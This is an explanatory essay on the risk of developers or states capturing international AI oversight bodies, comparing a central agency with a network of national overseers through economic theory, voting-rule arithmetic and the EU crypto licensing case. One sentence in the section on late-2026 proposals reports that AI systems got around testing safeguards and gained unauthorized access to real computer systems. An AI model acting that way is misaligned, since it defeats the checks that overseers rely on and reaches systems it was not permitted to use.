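# Capture risk in centralized and distributed international AI oversight

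## What is capture, and what are the two kinds of AI oversight being compared?

International oversight of AI means setting rules for AI systems and checking compliance across national borders. The present debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies build at very high cost. Governments could give the task to one international organization, or divide it among many national, regional and specialized bodies that cooperate. Under either arrangement, the overseers' decisions would be worth a great deal to the companies and to the states that host them, and some of those companies and states would try to influence the decisions in their favor. When such efforts succeed repeatedly, economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture.

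Capture occurs when those being overseen, or one powerful state, steadily steer an overseer's decisions away from its public purpose and towards their own interests. Critics also use the word as an insult for almost any decision that a company likes, so claims of capture need a test strict enough to rule some of them out.

### Testing an accusation of capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss offered a test for capture in their 2014 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture must first set out a defeasible idea of the public interest, an account of good policy that others can contest and evidence can overturn. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that standard and towards what the beneficiary wanted. Finally, the accuser must show that the beneficiary intended the shift and worked for it, and that its efforts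 could plausibly have produced it. Carpenter and Moss had industries and their regulators in mind, but the same steps apply to a government that pressures an international agency.

The public interest is harder to define for an international overseer than for a national one, because an international overseer answers to several publics that disagree. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. For facial recognition, this principle leads the European Union towards a ban, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognize ethnicity. An international official who followed either interpretation would look captured to the other side. The overseer's own mandate is probably the most workable standard, since the members have at least agreed to it in writing.

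Ordinary lobbying does not by itself meet the test for capture. If a developer sends engineers to a hearing to argue for a weaker rule and loses, it has acted with intent, but policy has not moved. If it wins because its engineers were right and the new rule protects people better, policy has moved, but towards the public interest.

Companies and regulators also want some of the same things. Roberts and colleagues point out that international standards bodies mainly produce rules that help companies grow by making regulation consistent. A common format for safety test results would save developers money and let governments compare models. An overseer that adopted the format would be agreeing with industry honestly, whatever the industry's motives.

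An oversight body can also fail through weakness or incompetence, which can look much like capture from outside but doesn't require any company or government to do anything. For example, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of them had since worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice, and the others faced no penalty because the text is not binding.

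The test's weak point is that intent is hard to prove, because some influence leaves no written record. An overseer may depend on the regulated party for the facts it needs (information capture), or its staff may come to share the industry's outlook without any bribe or threat (cultural capture). In such cases an observer may see the shift clearly and still struggle to show that anyone intended it. The test therefore errs towards finding no capture, so a failure to prove capture is only modest evidence that an overseer is independent.

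### Who gains, and in which direction

Two groups have the means and the motive to capture an international AI overseer. Developer capture is capture by the companies that build the most capable systems. State capture of an agency is capture of an international body by one government or bloc, through its leadership, staff, money or threats. (In writing on corruption, "state capture" usually means private interests taking over a national government, which is a different thing.)

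In practice, capture by a state and capture by companies can be hard to tell apart. A government that sees AI as a source of national strength has its own reasons to protect its leading companies, and the companies know it. Roberts and colleagues note that some industry figures have used talk of an arms race to press for both more public funding and less domestic regulation. If a government then took that position into an international agency, both the state and the developers would benefit, and an investigator would have to work out who had influenced whom.

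Capture can also loosen or tighten rules. The familiar kind loosens them, for example by removing a duty, delaying a deadline or widening an exemption. The other kind tightens them in ways that hurt competitors more than the company that asked for the change. A large developer may easily meet demanding licence requirements that keep a small one out of the market, so strict rules are poor evidence that a regulator is independent.

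This makes some requests from industry hard to interpret. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of the developer OpenAI, called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced AI, as did the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites them as the most prominent supporters of a centralized approach. The founders may have wanted protection from a dangerous technology, a barrier against later competitors, or both. The request alone isn't enough to tell, but it would help to look at the specific rules a company goes on to support and whom those rules would burden.

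An overseer of frontier AI might hold any of five powers: setting standards, testing models, inspecting companies and data centers, licensing, and declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which extra duties or consultations begin. Each power is a different target for anyone trying to capture the overseer.

| Power | Capture that loosens the rules | Capture that shuts out competitors |
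|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The standard merely describes what leading developers already do | The standard demands data or computing power that only they have |
| Testing | Evaluators get too little time or access to find dangerous abilities | Evaluators keep newcomers waiting while established firms go first |
| Inspecting | Inspectors give long notice and accept the company's own records | Inspectors concentrate on rivals, or pass on what they learn there |
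| Licensing | Officials approve nearly every application | Officials set fees and paperwork that only the largest firms can bear |
| Declaring a threshold crossed | Officials keep postponing the declaration | Officials place the threshold so that it catches only a rival's next model |

Capture does more harm when an overseer's powers are more binding. A captured tester misleads everyone who relies on its results, though other testers may catch the error. A captured licensing authority can approve a dangerous model or keep a safe one off the market, regardless of the test results.

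### From a central body to a network

A central body is a single international organization with authority over a defined set of AI matters. A network consists of several national, regional or specialized overseers that cooperate without a superior authority. These are the ends of a scale. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralization as a matter of degree and compare existing fields. Trade is near the centralized end, under the World Trade Organization, although that body does not handle every trade matter. Environmental policy is much closer to the other end, with hundreds of agreements that sometimes overlap. Some fragmentation will remain in any field because there is no world government.

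Cihon and colleagues suggest that governments could give a central body only part of AI to oversee, such as the most dangerous applications or the supply of large-scale computing power. The five powers can also be centralized to different degrees. Governments might agree on standards through a central body, leave testing to national institutes, and keep licensing to themselves. It makes sense to assess capture risk by looking at where each power lies, because a body that writes all the standards is a tempting target even if national governments issue every license.

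Many specialists prefer to stay near the network end. Kerry and colleagues argue that consolidation is premature because a network of many centers can adapt faster as the technology changes, and its redundancy protects it when any single part fails. Roberts and colleagues describe the present institutions as a weak "regime complex", a set of loosely linked bodies working on related problems. They would strengthen it rather than build an ambitious new agency, because rivalry between states makes such an agency unlikely to work. These arguments are mainly about speed and politics, and they don't establish whether a network would also be harder to capture.

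### Proposals and arrangements in late 2026

Governments have argued about this choice for some years. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Cihon and colleagues recount that the United States blocked it in the G7 and negotiations moved to the OECD. The debate resumed in a stronger form in September 2026, after AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

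Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They called on governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and consider founding a new international body, which could write standards, "enable verification" and convene governments once AI passes an agreed level of capability.

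Such an institution would be well toward the centralized end of the scale for standards and thresholds. Its power to test or inspect would depend on the meaning of "enable verification", which the signatories left open. They did not ask for an international license, and they asked UN members only to explore the idea of such an institution, not to commit to creating one.

The call remained open for others to join, and by the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were still absent, though France joined soon afterwards. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of brokering his own global agreement during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an institution without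 those two countries would oversee little of the frontier.

Today's international AI oversight is closer to a network. The UN's role has so far been advisory. Its members agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to start a scientific panel on AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly established the panel together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research, and the dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss policy, but neither can impose binding rules on developers.

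Testing happens mostly at the national level. Several governments run an AI safety institute, meaning a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, whatever its official name. These bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and some governments also cooperate in pairs. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, ministers undertook to explore closer cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway, including sharing practice on testing and evaluation. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway had by then been campaigning for a global institution for two months, so its government evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches.

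The most recent large agreement also fits the network model. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the commitments in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of testing tools and results, and better incident reporting. They left oversight with "competent national authorities" and agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on reporting would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's objection that the agreement lacks effective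 enforcement.

The two texts are useful for trying out the Carpenter and Moss test because five of the governments that launched the September call also signed the Paris text. In September, their leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and sufficient access for evaluators. In Paris, where companies took part, developers pledged to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices.

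If the September demand is the standard of the public interest, the later wording looks like a retreat. But the Paris signatories also committed to strict compliance with national safety standards, with independent third-party evaluation, so the shift is not clear-cut. The two texts also differ in kind, since the first is a demand addressed to companies and the second is a promise made by them. The companies' signatures show that they took part, not that any of them pushed for softer language. This record therefore doesn't support the accusation of capture, though drafts or minutes showing who asked for which words could.

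### Why neither arrangement is obviously safer

Cihon and colleagues write that centralization may make capture easier, because lobbying costs less when there is "a single locus of influence". But they also write that powerful actors could capture a set of parallel institutions, since these actors are better placed than smaller parties "to send representatives to every forum".

Each additional oversight body means more travel, monitoring and reporting for those who take part, and more need for scarce machine learning experts. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues observed that meetings spread around the world were already straining civil society groups, and they warned that a fragmented system might exclude many of those groups altogether. By contrast, a large developer or a major government can pay to send a delegation wherever one is needed.

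A network also allows forum shopping, which means choosing whichever of several bodies with overlapping authority is most likely to give the desired answer. Weak states and campaigners sometimes do this to get around a blocked negotiation, but power helps, and the United States has led most of the successful cases. Cihon and colleagues thought it plausible that leading AI companies similarly gain influence by taking part in some venues and neglecting others. The companies had sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

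A central body would limit that choice, but the authority that made it effective would also make its capture more damaging. Cihon and colleagues do not conclude that either kind of oversight is better. They think a central institution's vulnerability depends far more on the details of its design than on centralization itself.

Their two claims about capture can both be true because one concerns the cost of swaying a decision and the other concerns the advantage that rich participants have over poor ones. A central body could be cheap to lobby and still be the only place where a small state or a charity can afford to take part. Lobbying a network could be so expensive that only the richest companies and governments do it.

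## Is it cheaper to capture one overseer or many?

Cihon and colleagues suggest that a single body costs less to lobby, drawing on a theory that economists built for national regulators. The theory explains well why a few firms usually have more influence over a regulator than a large public does, but it gives conflicting answers on whether one overseer or several would better resist those firms. Most of this work was not written with AI in mind, so how well each argument applies depends on how well its assumptions fit a global overseer watching a handful of very large firms.

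### Why a few firms can beat a large public

The economist Mancur Olson concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will leave the work to others, even when all of them agree on the goal, unless they are coerced or separately rewarded for taking part. A person who helps to pay for a campaign bears the full cost of the contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit, and would receive that part anyway. A small group may act without coercion or separate rewards, because one member can gain enough from the campaign to justify paying for it alone.

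A developer can have much more reason to lobby than any member of the public, even when the public would lose more in total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weaker testing rule would save each of five developers €100 million and cost each of 100 million people €10. The public would lose €1 billion, twice what the developers would gain. If a campaign for the weaker rule costs €20 million, any one developer would profit even if it paid the whole bill, while no member of the public has a reason to spend more than €10 to stop it.

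Olson thought that even small groups usually spend less than would be best for the group, and that their largest members pay more than their share. If that holds for AI, one or two developers will do most of the lobbying and the others will benefit from it.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators, treating regulation as something industries buy from political parties with votes and money. If a policy costs each outsider only a little, outsiders have little reason to find out about it. His main example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. By his reckoning, the oil companies would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political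 power to try to control the entry of competitors.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where more farms owned trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucking. This fits the theory well. His figures on occupational licensing fit it much less well, and more than half of the relationships he estimated were not statistically significant. A later ProMarket essay praises the article overall but criticizes Stigler for overclaiming when he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

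The truck example also shows that organized opponents can resist, since the farmers often got their way against the railroads. A global AI overseer would hear from organized opponents too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists hospitals, schools, banks, lawyers and media companies among those whose business AI threatens and who might lobby a regulator. They would probably fight hard over AI products that compete with their own. They have much less reason to fight over how long evaluators get to test a new model for dangerous abilities, so on such questions the developers would mostly face the unorganized public.

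Olson's small-group condition holds at the frontier, where Ball notes that a few firms build the most capable systems. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson and Stigler directly and predicts that the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. But Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, which Stigler would not have expected. The public may also be less helpless than Olson's theory implies. Olson thought the theory was of little use for studying philanthropic organizations, and Ball reports ample philanthropic interest in funding AI governance.

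### Why the losing side still gets something

Stigler's theory had trouble explaining why regulators sometimes disappoint the industry they regulate. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of electric utilities that had to charge the same rate to customers beside the grid and customers 500 miles away. The economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 paper, "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation", offered a fuller account.

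Peltzman's regulator wants political support from both consumers and the industry. Support, M(p, π), falls as the price p that consumers pay rises and grows with the industry's profit π. The regulator raises the price until a further small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain through higher profit. Near the monopoly price, an increase adds almost nothing to profit but still angers consumers. The regulator therefore stops below that price, and consumers keep part of what they would have lost under a monopoly.

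For AI, the lightness of the rules can take the place of the price. International officials do not run for election, but they need budgets from member states, renewed appointments and cooperation from developers, so they too must satisfy several groups. A captured overseer would still enforce some rules that developers dislike, most likely those the public notices, so a few strict decisions are weak evidence of independence.

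Rules that hold back smaller competitors may still benefit the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives Peltzman's example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires proof that a drug is safe and effective. This requirement may protect patients even though its cost favors established companies.

### Madison's case for a larger polity

The classic argument for centralizing comes from the debate over the American constitution. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the good of the community. He thought a large republic would control factions better than a small one because it contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive to oppress the rest. If such a motive exists,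 the people who share it will find it harder to discover their strength and act together.

Madison worried mainly about majority factions. He relied on the majority to vote down a minority faction. A minority might "clog the administration", he wrote, but it could not carry out its plans under the forms of the constitution. This remedy works only if the majority notices what the minority is doing and cares enough to vote on it, and Olson and Stigler gave reasons to expect that it often won't.

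Leading AI developers are a very small minority faction. Moving oversight from the national to the global level wouldn't dilute their influence much, because the same few companies already sell worldwide and could easily find one another. Madison's argument applies better to states. A government may completely dominate its own national regulator, but it would be one member among many in a central body with equal votes. It could still use money or threats to gain more influence than its one vote provides, which Madison's argument doesn't address.

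### Dividing what each regulator knows

The argument for dividing oversight is much more recent. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) assumes that a firm has private information and that its regulators would hide what they discover if the firm paid them to. A government above the regulators designs their jobs and pay. It can have one regulator do all the monitoring or, as *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* summarizes the idea, have different agencies monitor different aspects of the firm's performance.

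A hypothetical example shows why splitting the work helps. A regulator finds a fault that a firm would like to hide. The regulator's silence is worth €6 million to a firm that is otherwise sound, but only €2 million to one with other faults that will cause it trouble anyway. A regulator that monitors everything knows which kind of firm it faces and can demand €6 million from the sound one. A regulator that sees only one part of the business can't tell, so it can ask for no more than €2 million if it wants to be sure the firm will accept.

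In this type of model, a lower price for silence protects the public because the government keeps its regulators honest by rewarding them at least as much for reporting a fault as the firm would for hiding it. When regulators can demand less from the firm, the government can spend less on these rewards. Laffont and Martimort obtain their result for regulators who make safe offers, meaning offers that the firm accepts whatever its private characteristics.

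The assumption about private information fits AI well, since developers know far more about their models than any outsider. The other assumptions fit less well. No world government exists to design the overseers' jobs and pay. National testing bodies often examine the same models and cooperate to share what they learn, so they don't each hold separate information. A company is also unlikely to influence a technical agency by paying for its silence when the agency depends on the company for access and expertise.

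The model supports separating tasks, but not necessarily using a network. A central body could put testing and licensing in separate offices with separate budgets, and a network could leave all the testing to one national institute. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators instead of one reduced the profit a firm could make from its private information, but also reduced economic efficiency.

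### Conditions that tip the result

Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000) examines Madison's presumption with a model of elections. Two parties compete in a set of districts that each have poor, middle-income and rich voters. Informed voters compare the parties' policies, while campaign spending sways uninformed ones. Only the rich have a lobby, and it gives parties money in return for policy.

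Each party ends up maximizing a weighted sum of the three classes' welfare. A poor or middle-income voter's weight is the informed share of that class. A rich voter's weight is α + ℓχG, where α is the informed share of the rich, ℓ the share of the rich who contribute to the lobby, χ the effectiveness of campaign spending and G the party's chance of winning. Campaign spending works only on uninformed voters, so if everyone is informed, χ is zero, all the weights are equal and the lobby gains nothing by contributing.

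Local and national capture are equal in this model under four conditions: the districts are identical and swing together, the national winner takes full control, voters are equally informed at both levels, and the rich are equally well organized at both levels. Bardhan and Mookherjee then relax these conditions. The table's parallels with AI oversight are loose because nobody elects an AI overseer.

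| Change from the benchmark | Effect in the model | Nearest parallel in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Voters know more about national politics | More capture locally | The press follows a central body more closely than national ones |
| The rich are harder to organize nationally | More capture locally | Weak, since the leading developers already work worldwide |
| Districts swing unpredictably on their own | Less capture locally, because a lobby gains less by backing a party that may lose | National governments change hands often |
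| Each district strongly favors one party | More capture locally | The same party appoints a national overseer's leaders for decades |
| Parties can move campaign money between unequal districts | National capture lies between the best and worst districts, or equals the worst | Lobbyists concentrate on the members of a central body that know least about AI |
| Rival parties share power nationally | Less capture nationally than in most districts | Opposing blocs on a governing board have to compromise |

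The parallel in the second row matters most here. Madison expected factions to have more trouble organizing in a larger republic, which is plausible for landowners or creditors scattered over a continent but not for five or ten companies. If centralizing oversight doesn't make it harder for companies to organize, the case for it depends largely on whether people watch a central body more closely and whether its members are willing to check one another.

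Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that the answer depends on the setting and can only be found through evidence. The little evidence they cited, from a schooling program in Bangladesh and voter surveys in India, did not support the idea that local governments are easier to capture.

Later models have also given conditional answers. *Does Centralization Affect the Number and Size of Lobbies?* (Redoano, 2010) models two regions whose citizens decide whether to pay the fixed cost of forming a lobby. Centralizing made no difference when the regions were identical. When the regions differed and people within each held fairly similar views, a central government faced fewer lobbies per region. Its policy nevertheless moved further from what it would have been without them, so the number of lobbies is a poor measure of capture.

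Costa Lima, Moreira and Verdier (2017), in *Centralized Decision Making and Informed Lobbying*, found that centralization reduces capture when lobbies want similar things and increases it when they are polarized. Developers from different countries might all oppose a testing deadline but disagree sharply over which country's firms should get licenses. If the result carries over to AI, a central body would be safer for setting the deadline than for issuing the licenses.

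### What attendance costs do to the weaker side

Cihon and colleagues pointed out that every extra forum costs money to attend, but none of these models includes that cost. To see how much it could matter, suppose attending a forum costs €0.2 million a year in travel, staff time and reporting. A public-interest group has €1 million a year, a developer has €10 million, and both attend every forum and spend the rest on persuasion.

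Attending each forum costs the group 20% of its budget and the developer 2%. With one forum, the group has €0.8 million left and the developer has €9.8 million, so the group supplies 7.5% of the €10.6 million the two spend on lobbying. With three forums, it supplies €0.4 million of €9.8 million, or 4.1%. With five, it has nothing left after paying to attend, while the developer still has €9 million. For n forums, up to five, the group's share is (1 − 0.2n) / (11 − 0.4n).

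Money is a crude measure of influence, and a real group would skip some forums rather than attend all five with no money left for research. But the developer would then be unopposed in the skipped forums.

The disadvantage would disappear if every forum let people take part remotely at no real cost. The group would supply €1 million of €11 million, or 9.1%, whether there was one forum or fifty. But remote access probably wouldn't replace the informal conversations around a meeting, so some of the gap would remain.

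Groups can also divide the work. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes advocacy groups as watchdogs who use regulatory hearings to change a proposed rule. In its model, the better form of regulation depends partly on how effective those watchdogs are. Suppose five groups with €1 million each cover one forum each in a network of five and share what they learn. Together they have €4 million left against the developer's €9 million, or 31% of the total. If all five attended a single central forum separately, they would have €4 million against €9.8 million, or 29%, so the network would now be slightly better for them. Sharing one delegate at the central forum would raise their share to 33%, so cooperation among the groups matters more than the number of forums.

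A network can also be more expensive to capture if each overseer must be persuaded separately. Suppose winning over one body costs €3 million, plus €200,000 for attendance. The developer could win a single central body for €3.2 million. Three bodies would cost €9.6 million, nearly its whole budget, and five would cost €16 million, more than it has. How many it needs to win depends on the rule for combining their decisions. But if one technical study persuades all five, the developer pays for the study once and the total is only €4 million, so a network is expensive to capture only if its members reach their decisions independently.

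### A central body is a larger prize

So far the developer's budget has been fixed, but a company bases its lobbying spending partly on what it can win. Suppose a favorable decision is worth €20 million to a developer in each of five equal markets, so one central decision covering all five is worth €100 million. If winning over any overseer costs €30 million, it is worthwhile for the developer to win over the central body but not any national overseer.

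In general, a central body that replaces n equal and independent overseers has to cost n times as much to capture as each of them did, or it becomes a more attractive target. A body that replaces five small national agencies may well have better-paid staff and closer press coverage than any of them, but these advantages seem unlikely to make it five times as expensive to capture. Stigler thought the cost of obtaining favorable legislation probably rises more slowly than the size of the industry seeking it. If the same is true of influencing an overseer, the cost of capturing a central body would tend to rise more slowly than its value to lobbyists.

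Opponents with large stakes would also spend more. Ball warns that a centralized regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where many industries could try to slow AI down, and proposes that government authorize several competing private overseers instead. Ball writes about the United States, but a global body would attract the same industries from many countries. The ordinary public would not increase its spending in the same way. In the example, merging five markets multiplies the developer's stake by five but leaves each citizen's stake unchanged, so Olson's imbalance gets worse.

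Capturing a central body can also give a group influence beyond its own jurisdiction. Redoano points out that a group in one jurisdiction may persuade a central policy maker to take resources from another, which is impossible when the two are fully independent. Those who lose may also have no other authority to turn to. In AI, a government could try to use a global licensing authority against another country's developers.

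A developer that wanted to keep out new competitors would also get limited value from capturing one national licensing authority, and much more from capturing a global one, because newcomers shut out of one country can still build and sell their models in others. Stigler argued that nobody can effectively regulate just one part of an integrated market. In his data, states licensed occupations with a national market, such as engineering and accounting, only partially or not at all.

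## When does one captured member defeat a whole network?

The number of overseers in a network matters less than the rule for combining their decisions. In the earlier lobbying example, a network cost more to capture than a central body because the developer had to win over several members. If any single approval were enough, the developer could concentrate on whichever member was easiest to persuade.

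If one small country's approval opened every market, it would be worth as much as a central body's approval. That country's regulator would then attract as much lobbying as a central body, but it would probably have fewer staff and less press attention to help it resist.

### When one approval is enough

Under a one-approval rule, a developer may proceed once any one member of the network approves. Governments usually arrive at this rule through mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's approval. Companies then apply only once, and regulators don't repeat each other's assessments.

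Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a central body has a 20% risk of capture and each of five network members has a 10% risk. A captured overseer will approve a dangerous model that an honest one would refuse. Suppose also that the risks are independent, meaning that one member's capture doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption favors the network, because regulators often rely on the same information, as many did when they accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

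The network holds only if all five members stay honest, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%. Its 41% risk of failure is about twice the central body's 20%, although each member's risk is only 10%. For the network to match the central body, each member's risk p must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.2, which gives about 4.4%.

Adding members makes this worse. A network of 27 members, the size of the EU, would fail 94% of the time at the same 10% risk per member, and the break-even risk would fall to about 0.8%. Risk also varies between real members, and a single member with a risk above 20% makes the network more dangerous than the central body, however low the others' risks are.

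Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied since 30 December 2024, a crypto company needs approval from only one member country. National authorities issue the licenses, and each license serves as a "passport" to the rest of the 27-member bloc, according to PYMNTS.

Malta soon became the test case when the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, examined how Malta's regulator, the MFSA, had licensed one crypto firm. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025) says the review found that the MFSA had a good level of resources but could improve how it assessed applications. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers could not see why the MFSA had not made the firm fix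 key deficiencies during licensing. The MFSA (2025) emphasized that it was "largely meeting expectations". One of its officials, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt that the reviewers had rated its supervision largely compliant and its licensing partially compliant.

These accounts contain no sign that the firm sought lenient treatment, so the episode doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Malta does want the business. Buttigieg said that carrying out the recommendations would make the country better at both attracting and supervising companies. For the other 26 countries, it hardly matters whether a weak assessment comes from capture, haste or a wish for investment, because the license has the same effect.

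In the AMF's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European framework* (2025), regulators in France, Austria and Italy objected to the arrangement. They asked for ESMA to supervise the major crypto firms directly, calling this the only way to avoid "opportunistic choices between countries". They warned that national authorities might otherwise have to take precautionary measures against firms licensed by another country. These regulators were not neutral, since they lose influence when firms go elsewhere, but their complaint fits the incentives a passport creates.

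A one-approval network can still turn many applicants away. *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway* (Turner, 2026) reports that Europe had about 3,000 registered crypto firms before MiCA and 244 authorized ones by July 2026, and that even the large exchange Binance was winding down its EU services. This is decent evidence that the national authorities were not simply competing to approve everyone. But the totals don't show how many of the firms without authorization applied, or how many of the 244 went to the most lenient authority.

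EU institutions have mostly responded by trying to centralize. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed moving supervision of all crypto service providers to ESMA. The proposals would also let ESMA order a national regulator to correct serious shortcomings and suspend a firm's cross-border rights (Bird & Bird, *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*). Finance ministers agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that they wanted ESMA to oversee the most significant cross-border trading venues and the major bodies that settle trades. Talks with the European Parliament come next.

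Forum shopping includes choosing a lenient licensing authority, but governments also shop among the bodies that write rules. Cihon and colleagues write that governments can move an issue to another venue, abandon an organization, create a new one, or work in several at once and make them compete. When a UN trade and development body took up intellectual property, richer states tried to move the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and later to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing states. Governments may also choose a powerless forum to satisfy voters who want action without accepting any real constraint.

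### Majority decisions

If the five members decide by majority, someone has to capture at least three of them. There are ten possible sets of three members, and the probability that only the members of a given set are captured is 0.1^3 × 0.9^2, which gives a total of 0.81% across the ten sets. Including the chance of four or five captured members raises the total to 0.86%. Each member's risk could rise to about 33% before the network became as risky as the central body.

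Each EU country appoints a member of the European Medicines Agency's main committee on human medicines. If the members can't reach a consensus on a recommendation, the majority decides, so one lenient national expert can't carry the decision alone.

Members can also represent interests instead of countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certifying wood. Its General Assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Even if timber companies controlled the whole economic chamber, they would have only a third of the votes.

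By the arithmetic, majority rule protects very well against the capture of one member, but it requires governments to accept being outvoted. Few would let other countries' regulators approve a model that they themselves considered a threat to their security, and the United States and China seem especially unlikely to. Binding majority votes would also give the members collective authority over each member, which would bring the network close to being a central body with national overseers as its voting board.

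### When every member must approve

Under an all-approval rule, a developer may proceed only if every member approves. A dangerous model then gets through only if all five members are captured, which has a probability of 0.1^5, or 0.001%. The break-even member risk is 0.2^(1/5), about 72%. One member with a risk below 20% is enough to make the network safer than the central body, even if the other four would approve anything.

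Export controls come closest in practice to a rule that every member must approve. Groups of governments coordinate their controls on missile technology, nuclear supplies and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Trager and colleagues note that such groups have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter. Members don't each have to approve every sale, but they are expected to respect one another's refusals, so one refusal can count for the whole group.

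The usual arguments for networks work best under this rule. Cihon and colleagues observe that a decentralized system would fail completely only if all its parts failed at once. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where data can still arrive by another route when one connection fails. But a developer seeking permission is like the data, so under a one-approval rule the extra routes help the developer get past the overseers who refuse.

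Redundancy does help find dangers. If five institutes test the same model and governments will act on a warning from any one of them, a single honest and competent tester can protect everyone. This is effectively an all-approval rule, since the model passes only if every tester stays silent.

The first drawback of requiring every approval is delay. If each of five regulators independently takes more than six months over 20% of applications, a developer that needs all five will wait more than six months 67% of the time. Negotiations can also slow down as more parties have to agree. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took eight months to negotiate tariff cuts in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months. The later talks also covered far more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference.

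Another drawback of requiring consensus is that every member gains a veto, which it can use to bargain for something unrelated. Trager and colleagues note that consensus decisions tend in practice to give powerful states more influence. A small country that blocks an agreement may face heavy pressure to give way, while a large one can usually hold out.

### Capture that blocks a rival

A captured overseer can also refuse a safe model because an established developer or a foreign government wants to keep it off the market. This kind of capture reverses the ranking of the rules. Under the all-approval rule, a single captured member can block a rival, so the risk of a wrongful refusal is 41%. Under the one-approval rule, the rival can apply to another member, so blocking it requires capturing all five.

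The table assumes that each member has the same 10% risk of capture for either purpose, and the central body the same 20%.

| Decision rule | A dangerous model gets through | A rival's safe model gets blocked | Break-even member risk, wrongful approval | Break-even member risk, wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 41% | 0.001% | 4.4% | 72% |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 33% | 33% |
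| All approve | 0.001% | 41% | 72% | 4.4% |
| Central body | 20% | 20% | – | – |

Wrongly approving a model can do more harm than wrongly blocking one. If regulators wrongly block a model, its developer loses money and customers lose a choice, but the developer can reapply. If they wrongly approve a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the damage may be permanent. This seems a good reason to require every regulator's approval for a narrow class of very dangerous capabilities, but not for ordinary products, where vetoes would mostly protect established companies.

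### The rule AI developers face

No single approval rule covers AI worldwide. A developer can choose where to train a model, and training mainly requires satisfying the country where the data center is. Training therefore comes close to needing only one government's approval, much as seabed mining companies can look for a willing government to sponsor them. But each government can decide whether to let the model be sold in its own market.

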